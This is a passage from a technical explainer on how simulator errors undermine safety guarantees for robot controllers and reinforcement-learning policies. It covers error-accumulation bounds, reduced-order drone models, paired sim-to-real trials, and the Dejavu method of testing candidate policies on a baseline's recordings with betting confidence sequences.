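Before the robot tries a new setting, engineers should record the predicted margin and its standard deviation, including measurement noise, and then compare them with the measured margin. If the model is correct, the measured margin falls more than two standard deviations below the prediction in about 2.3% of trials. Three such misses in 20 trials would occur about 1% of the time, so they are a good reason to stop and revise the model. Any single miss near the limit is also worth checking.

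A trend in smaller errors can also warn of a larger one. Suppose the measured margin falls short of the simulator's prediction by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 as a gain increases in equal steps. If the shortfall doubles again at the next step, it will be 0.40, and a predicted margin of 0.3 would then mean a real margin of about −0.1.

Engineers can also check each approval by recalculating it without the simulator's prior mean. In the earlier example, this changes the lower bound from 0.4 to −0.6, so the approval depends entirely on the simulator. In such a case, they can first try a setting partway towards the new one. Repeating the calculation with half the lengthscale or a larger multiplier shows which approvals depend on those choices.

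Real measurements can disprove a slope bound. If two settings are a distance $D$ apart, their measured margins can differ by at most $LD + 2E$. With $L = 2$, $E = 0.05$ and $D = 0.1$, the limit is 0.3, so a measured drop of 0.35 means that $L$ or $E$ is too small. A smaller drop doesn't confirm the bound at more distant settings, because margins often fall more steeply near an instability.

Rerunning the starting controller every few trials helps separate simulator error from changes in the robot, such as a warmer motor. If the controller's margin has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, the earlier measurements no longer describe the robot's current condition, and further expansion should wait until the margin recovers.

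Before using the hardware, engineers can also run the full tuning procedure on a second simulator that contains physics missing from the first, such as an extra 50 milliseconds of delay. They should keep S0, the prior and all constants unchanged. If the algorithm violates a constraint there, its settings are not cautious enough for an error of that size.

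## How simulator errors affect guarantees in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the simulator has to predict the result of every action, not just one safety margin for a whole trial. Small errors in these predictions can add up to a large error in the predicted cost of the episode.

### How small errors add up

Tangri and Calliess bound the effect of simulator errors on guarantees in their paper on testing simulator-trained policies. They measure the error of a single prediction by the *total variation distance*, the smallest possible probability that the simulated and real outcomes differ. For example, if a robot slips in 2% of simulated steps and 3% of real ones, the distance is 0.01.

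Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the average distance over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator, with less weight on later steps, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the distance between the simulated and real starting states. If each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$, the policy's expected costs on the robot and in the simulator satisfy

$$\big|C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{sim}}\big| \;\leq\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0 + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

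A robot that incurs the highest cost at every step has a total discounted cost of $c_{\max}(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so one wrong prediction can change the cost of the rest of the episode by at most this much. The simulator can be wrong at any step, and adding up the chances of an error, with the same discounting, gives $\gamma\varepsilon_T/(1-\gamma)$. The bound is the product of these two quantities, so it contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice, and a horizon ten times as long makes it roughly a hundred times as large.

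Suppose a legged robot never falls in the simulator, but on the real floor it has a 1% chance of falling at every step. After it falls, it stays down and incurs a cost of 1 per step. The starting states match, so $\varepsilon_0 = 0$.

| Discount factor | Highest possible cost | Bound for a 1% error | This robot's real cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

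With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot incurs only half the cost that the bound allows. But the bound depends on the *average* error, and a different robot can reach the bound exactly. Suppose the real robot always falls on its first step, and the simulator is right about everything after that. The first step carries 1% of the weight in the average, so $\varepsilon_T$ is again 0.01, and the real cost is 99. Tightening the bound requires knowing more about where the errors occur.

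*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) states a similar bound for rewards, with the same factor of $(1-\gamma)^2$. It focuses on problems where the dynamics differ greatly and warns that simulated samples need careful handling in those cases.

### When the bound is too loose to use

A safety claim requires the bound to be smaller than the margin between the simulated cost and the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and the simulated cost is 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, an average error of up to 1.1% is small enough. With 0.99, the error must be below about 0.01%. Even if engineers could observe every disagreement between simulator and robot, they would need about 30,000 steps without one to support that figure. At the same discount factor, once the error exceeds about 1%, the bound is higher than any cost the robot could incur, so it gives no information.

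Part of the looseness comes from the total variation distance, which ignores how far apart two predictions are. Suppose a car's next position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A simulator that places the car a quarter of a millimetre too far to the left at every step has an error of 1%, the same as one that is right 99% of the time and wrong by a metre otherwise. The Wasserstein distance in SPiDR's theory takes the size of the miss into account, but to use it engineers need a limit on how sharply future cost can change between neighbouring states.

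The bound also assumes that every disagreement could raise an episode's cost from zero to the maximum. Tangri and Calliess derive it from an exact formula that weights each error by how much it changes the expected future cost. If the legged robot can get up again, and future cost therefore never varies by more than 2 between states, a 1% error changes the total by at most 1.98 instead of 99. Feedback that corrects small deviations therefore limits the error in the simulator's cost estimate as well as protecting the robot.

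### When the real robot is outside the assumed set

Most guarantees for simulator-trained policies avoid this bound by assuming that the real robot belongs to a known set of models. For SafeAPT, Kaushik and colleagues explicitly assume that the real robot's unknown parameters lie within a given set of feasible values. If they don't, the guarantee no longer applies, and nothing in the training software shows this.

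For example, suppose a walking robot has a cost budget of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, and each stumble costs 1. Engineers train it in simulators where the chance of stumbling ranges from 1 to 3% per step. Its expected discounted cost is at most 3, so it stays within budget in every simulator. On a dusty factory floor, the robot stumbles in 6% of steps, which raises its expected cost to 6 and puts it over budget.

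The training software used no information about the floor. It would have produced the same policy, predicted cost and margin of 2 for a clean floor, so the engineers could not have detected the problem from any number they had.

Adapting the policy on the robot may not solve the problem either. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains across a family of constrained Markov decision processes and adjusts the policy's level of risk during deployment. This can help the robot respond to differences within the family, but if no member of the family has a slippery floor, the policy has had no training on one.

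Real runs can reveal the error, but only after the robot has taken the risk. In the stumbling example, ten episodes would have an average cost of about 6 instead of 3 or less, a difference too large to attribute to chance if stumbles are independent. A normal average would be weaker evidence that the simulators are accurate, because the dust might lie only in a corner that the robot has not yet visited. Disagreement among the simulators can also be a warning. On their project page, As and colleagues show it spiking when a robot stumbles or flips. But if all the simulators model a clean floor, their predictions may agree until the robot falls.

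Good task performance is a poor substitute for these checks. Kim and colleagues note that a robot can keep placing objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or keep avoiding collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) tested a drone policy in a more detailed simulator than the one used for training. Across 100 flights, the cost of tracking the commanded velocity differed by only 13.2% between the two simulators, but the average deepest intrusion into an obstacle's boundary grew from 0.1 to 18.8 mm. The paper attributes the change to noise missing from the first simulator and to a low-level controller that responded differently.

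The worst intrusion was 97.1 mm, and the paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to allow for it. A physical drone then flew a tenth of the test cases without entering an obstacle's boundary. By the formula for trials without violations, ten such flights are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26%.

### From a simplified model to the full robot

Engineers sometimes simplify a simulator on purpose, so they know what it leaves out. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, train a drone policy on a *reduced-order model*, which contains only position and velocity. This model assumes that the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. In the full-order model, a low-level controller must rotate the drone to that tilt, which takes time.

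Their theorem relates the loss of safety to how well this controller works. Let $e_t$ be the expected difference between actual and commanded tilt at step $t$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the error remains at the next step, and a change in the command adds $\beta$ times the size of the change. If the commands change by at most $D$ in total over a flight, then

$$P(\text{safe for the whole flight}) \;\geq\; 1 - \delta - \frac{L\,(e_0 + \beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

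Here $\delta$ is the violation probability that training permits in the reduced model, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error changes the distribution of the drone's next state. The fraction $(e_0 + \beta D)/(1-\alpha)$ bounds the tracking error summed over the whole flight.

The proof follows a simplified flight and a full flight until they first differ. At each step, the chance of a difference is at most $L$ times the tilt error, and adding these chances gives the last term. The factor for the remaining horizon appears only once here because the theorem concerns the probability of any violation, not the number of steps the drone spends in danger afterwards.

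Engineers can compensate for poor tracking by training to a stricter limit. If the last term is 0.03 and they need a 95% chance of safety, they can set $\delta$ to 0.02. In practice, the term may be far too large for this. For example, a tilt error of one radian changes the drone's horizontal speed by about 0.49 m/s in a step of 0.05 s. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, $L$ is about 3.9 per radian. To keep the loss of safety below ten percentage points, the tracking errors over the entire flight would have to total less than 1.5 degrees.

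Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The goal lay on the boundary of the safe region, so any horizontal overshoot was a violation. They kept the policy fixed and varied the low-level controller's natural frequency from 2 to 12 rad/s and its damping ratio from 0.2 to 1. They ran each combination from 100 starting conditions. Violations occurred only when the frequency was at most 5 rad/s and the damping ratio was at most 0.6. The drone also tracked its tilt commands worst in this range.

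This supports the link between tracking and safety, but it doesn't test the bound. The published drone equations contain no random disturbances, so two slightly different tilts always lead to different next states, and no finite $L$ satisfies the theorem. The training limit was also weaker than the theorem requires because it applied to an average over all steps. A limit of 0.025 therefore permits roughly 2.5% of the steps to be unsafe, whereas the theorem allows an expected 0.025 unsafe steps in the whole flight.

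The theorem covers only the error from leaving out the tilt dynamics. It assumes that the reduced model is exact whenever the actual tilt matches the command, and that the drone's position and velocity do not affect its rotation. A wrong mass or an airflow that twists the drone at high speed would be a separate error, also with no warning sign.

### Measuring the error with paired trials

The gap measurements described earlier compared single steps, but engineers can also compare whole trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes methods that run the same task in simulation and on the robot, such as moving a box from the same starting position, and use the differences to correct many simulated results. One of these methods, SureSim, works best when the difference is nearly constant. For this method, a simulator that overstates clearance by 3 cm every time is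 therefore more useful than one that is right on average but off by 3 cm in either direction.

Here a bad simulator leads to more real trials or a weaker certificate, and the result does not depend on an assumed set of models. But the robot has to run the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe, as in the first runs on hardware described earlier.

### Dejavu: judging a policy before it acts

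Tangri and Calliess's method, *Dejavu*, avoids those runs. It uses the simulator only to produce *candidates*, which are new policies that might replace the *baseline* policy already running on the robot. Engineers test a candidate on recordings of the baseline to decide whether to promote it.

This is possible because the baseline is partly random and sometimes takes the actions that the candidate prefers. Suppose a robot reaches one corner per episode. The baseline cuts the corner 20% of the time, and the candidate would cut it 30% of the time. Cutting the corner has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 1, and taking it wide costs nothing. In 1,000 recorded episodes, the baseline cuts the corner 200 times and incurs a total cost of 20. The candidate would cut it 1.5 times as often, so each of those costs is multiplied by 1.5. The candidate's estimated average cost is therefore 30/1,000,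 or 0.03, which is correct even though the candidate has never controlled the robot.

This technique is called *importance weighting*. In an episode with many steps, the weights multiply:

$$C_{\text{real}}(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w_t\, c_t\Big], \qquad w_t = \prod_{i \leq t} \frac{\tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the baseline, $\tilde\pi$ the candidate and $c_t$ the recorded cost at step $t$. The formula contains no model of the robot. The probability of an episode depends on the policy's choices and on the robot's responses, and the responses to a given action are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The simulator's accuracy therefore cannot affect the validity of the test.

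The weights are also the method's main difficulty. Two policies that differ very little at each step can still produce extreme weights after a thousand steps. The test needs a known limit on the weights, so Dejavu caps each cumulative weight $w_t$, at about 2.7 in the experiments. Whenever the cap takes effect, the test underestimates the candidate's cost and could pass an unsafe policy. To keep this rare, the training procedure penalizes candidates for moving far from the baseline. Each promotion is therefore a small change, and large improvements take many promotions.

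Some other algorithms cap each step's weight before multiplying the weights together. Tangri and Calliess prove that with a cap of 1, a common choice, the estimate could never exceed the baseline's cost on average, so the test would miss any cost the candidate adds.

### A test that can stop at any time

Engineers would like to stop collecting data as soon as a candidate passes. With an ordinary statistical test, this gives a bad candidate extra chances to pass by luck, as does waiting for 59 clean trials in a row. Dejavu uses a *betting confidence sequence*, whose bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so stopping early doesn't invalidate it.

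The test works like a series of bets that the candidate's cost is below the limit. The capital starts at $K_0 = 1$, and after each recorded episode it becomes

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\big(1 + \lambda_n (m - Y_n)\big).$$

$Y_n$ is the episode's weighted cost as a share of its largest possible value, $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale, and $\lambda_n$ is the stake. The algorithm must choose the stake before it sees the episode. If $m = 0.5$, and $\lambda_n = 1$ and $Y_n = 0.1$ in every episode, the capital grows by a factor of 1.4 each time.

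If the candidate's true average cost is at or above the limit, no choice of stakes makes the capital grow on average. The chance that the capital reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, however long the betting continues. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the algorithm promotes the candidate once the capital reaches 20, which takes nine episodes in this example.

### One error allowance for all updates

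A robot in long-term use might test dozens of candidates. If each test had a 5% chance of promoting an unsafe one, the sum of those chances would reach 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu instead fixes a total allowance $\alpha$ for the robot's lifetime and divides it among the tests in fractions of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

The algorithm recycles the shares because they would otherwise soon become too small to be useful. After a promotion, it reuses the level of the successful test for the next test. This is valid because a safe promotion uses none of the allowance, while an unsafe one has already caused the failure counted in the guarantee. After a refusal, the baseline stays in place and the algorithm reuses its recordings for the next candidate.

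In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 7.5%. Under the published formula, the first test has at most a 1.9% probability of promoting an unsafe candidate. If it promotes its candidate, the limit for the next test is 2.7%, and if it does not, the limit is 0.9%. Over a long run of promotions, the limit approaches 4.8% instead of zero.

The procedure then repeats these steps:

1. Train a candidate in the simulator, beginning with the baseline, and freeze it.
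2. Compute its weighted cost on the baseline's existing recordings.
3. If the bound is still above the limit, let the baseline run more episodes and check again. Give up when the data budget runs out or the candidate seems unlikely to pass.
4. If the candidate passes, make it the new baseline and start a new set of recordings.

The theorem states that the probability of ever running a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit is at most $\alpha + \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the chance that the initial policy was unsafe. With $\alpha_0$ at 2.5%, this bound was 10%. As with SOOPER, the guarantee limits the expected cost, not the cost of each episode.

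### What a bad simulator costs

A candidate needs *slack*, the distance between its weighted cost on the robot and the limit. Tangri and Calliess prove that a candidate that met a stricter limit $\tilde\ell$ in the simulator has a slack of at least

$$s \;\geq\; (\ell - \tilde\ell) - \varepsilon,$$

apart from a small correction for very long episodes. Here $\ell$ is the real limit and $\varepsilon$ is the accumulation bound from the beginning of this section. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% error, $\varepsilon$ is 99 and the formula promises nothing. In SPiDR's setting, an error of that size could undermine the safety claim. In Dejavu, engineers lose only their forecast of how much data they will need, and the candidate can still pass if it performs well on the recordings.

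The amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to $1/s$, where $s$ is the slack, and in proportion to $1/s^2$ when the weighted costs vary widely. An unsafe candidate has negative slack, so more data does not help.

Even a perfect candidate needs many episodes to pass the test, because weighted costs can still range widely when the weights are capped. In one experiment, each episode had 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 5, but a single weighted cost could in principle reach 272. At the level of the first test, the capital has to grow 53-fold, which would take at least 427 episodes even if none had any cost. The published formula gives an average of at least about 700 episodes with a slack of 3 and about 1,060 with a slack of 2, which exceeds the experiment's budget of 1,024 per test.

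A simulator could also help reduce the variance of the estimates by predicting part of the cost. Tangri and Calliess decided against this because it would triple the range of the statistic in every test, whether or not the predictions were good.

### Three simulated benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds for each. They used a second simulator in place of the real robot and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

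| Task | What costs 1 | Cost limit | How the "real" system differed | Average "real" steps per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner | Each step faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | 9.57 million |
| PointGoal, navigation between hazards | Each step in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Similar changes, plus a delay of one step | 8.65 million |
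| IcyLake, a walk across a 4 × 4 grid | Each visit to an icy tile | 1.4 | Moves succeeded 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 million |

They compared it with SPiDR and with two methods that learn from real data, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI).

| Method | How it produces a new policy | Test before the policy runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
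| CPO | Trains directly on the "real" system | None | Highest reward, but often ran unsafe policies |
| SPiDR | Trains in randomized simulators with a penalty | None | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Trains on a fifth of the "real" episodes | On the other four fifths | Safe, but barely improved |
| Dejavu | Trains in one simulator | On the baseline's recordings | Stayed within its allowance, with the most reward among the safe methods |

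HCPI made little progress, which shows how much data such tests can use up when training has to draw on the same data. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it allowed a 7.5% chance of error in each test, so the total allowed chance of error grows with every candidate tested.

In the comparison, SPiDR's good safety record in PointGoal came partly from tuning on the "real" system. SPiDR used no "real" data for training, but the researchers chose its penalty weight by running up to five values on three seeds each in the "real" system and keeping the values that gave the fewest unsafe policies. They did not count these runs as data. SPiDR's simulators also varied only one parameter per task, so in PointGoal they did not include the delay.

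Twenty seeds are too few to confirm Dejavu's 10% limit. Even if no run on a task had ever used an unsafe policy, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

### What Dejavu still assumes

Dejavu removes the assumption about the simulator but keeps several others, the most important being that the initial policy is safe. Engineers can verify this with the same kind of betting test, but the robot has to run the policy during the test. In two of the tasks, this took 256 episodes. The researchers also chose the initial policies for these tasks by evaluating them under the most adverse "real" conditions, which engineers with a physical robot could not do.

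The theorem requires the weights to stay below the cap, but they sometimes exceeded it in the experiments, so the theorem did not strictly apply to these runs. The share of the total weight that remained after capping averaged 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for PointGoal and 0.98 for IcyLake, where 1 would mean that the cap never took effect. If the runner's share were 0.80 at every step, capping could lower the estimated cost by up to 20, four times the cost limit. The real bias was probably much smaller, since most steps incurred no cost.

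The baseline also has to choose its actions with some randomness, because there are no recordings to reweight for actions it never takes. Most hand-tuned controllers always give the same command in the same state, so engineers would have to add random variation and make sure the robot remains safe with it.

Engineers must not use the current baseline's recordings or test results to train or choose the next candidate. They therefore cannot make an obvious improvement, recalibrating the simulator on the latest data, until a promotion starts a new set of recordings.

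Finally, the robot's dynamics and its distribution of starting states must not change. If a motor wears out, the recordings no longer match how the robot behaves, and the test does not detect the mismatch. Tangri and Calliess leave changing dynamics and robots that operate without resets to future work.

Dejavu's main limitation, according to its paper, is the amount of data it needs. At the race car's 60 steps per second, the runner's 9.57 million steps would take 44 hours. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot that works all day, since the baseline does useful work while it collects data, but it would be far too long for a drone with a ten-minute battery. Nobody has yet reported testing Dejavu on a physical robot.

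### Which guarantees depend on the simulator

Dejavu can test candidates from any source, so engineers could train with SPiDR's penalty and then use Dejavu to decide whether the result may run. The penalty would make a candidate more likely to pass, and the guarantee would no longer depend on choosing the penalty's weight correctly.

Other methods use real data but still depend partly on the simulator. Wendl and colleagues learn the model behind SOOPER's switching rule from robot data, but they still need a fallback that is safe under all the dynamics considered plausible at the start. Curcio and colleagues leave tighter links between their simulated verification and real-world guarantees to future work.

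| Method | What it guarantees | What must be true of the simulator | Effect of a larger simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical verification in simulation | A low failure rate in simulation | It must match the robot for the result to carry over | The real failure rate can be higher, without any signal |
| Worst-case training | Cost within budget for every model in a set | The set includes the real robot | The guarantee lapses |
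| SPiDR | Expected cost within budget on the robot | The assumed limit on the gap is correct | The guarantee lapses |
| Guide trained under disturbances | Safety for all dynamics within some distance | The robot is within that distance | The guarantee lapses |
| SafeAPT | A limited chance of violation per trial | Simulated scores are realistic, given their assumed uncertainty | A dangerous policy can pass before real data corrects its score |
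| SOOPER with a simulator-trained fallback | Expected cost within budget in every episode | The initial set of plausible models includes the robot | The fallback may be unsafe or take over too late |
| Reduced-order training | A minimum probability of a safe flight | It is exact except for the tracking error | Poor tracking lowers the probability, and other errors void it |
| Paired trials | A bound on real performance | Nothing | More real trials of the new policy, or a weaker bound |
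| Dejavu | A limited chance of ever running a policy with too high an expected cost | Nothing | More baseline episodes and more refused candidates |
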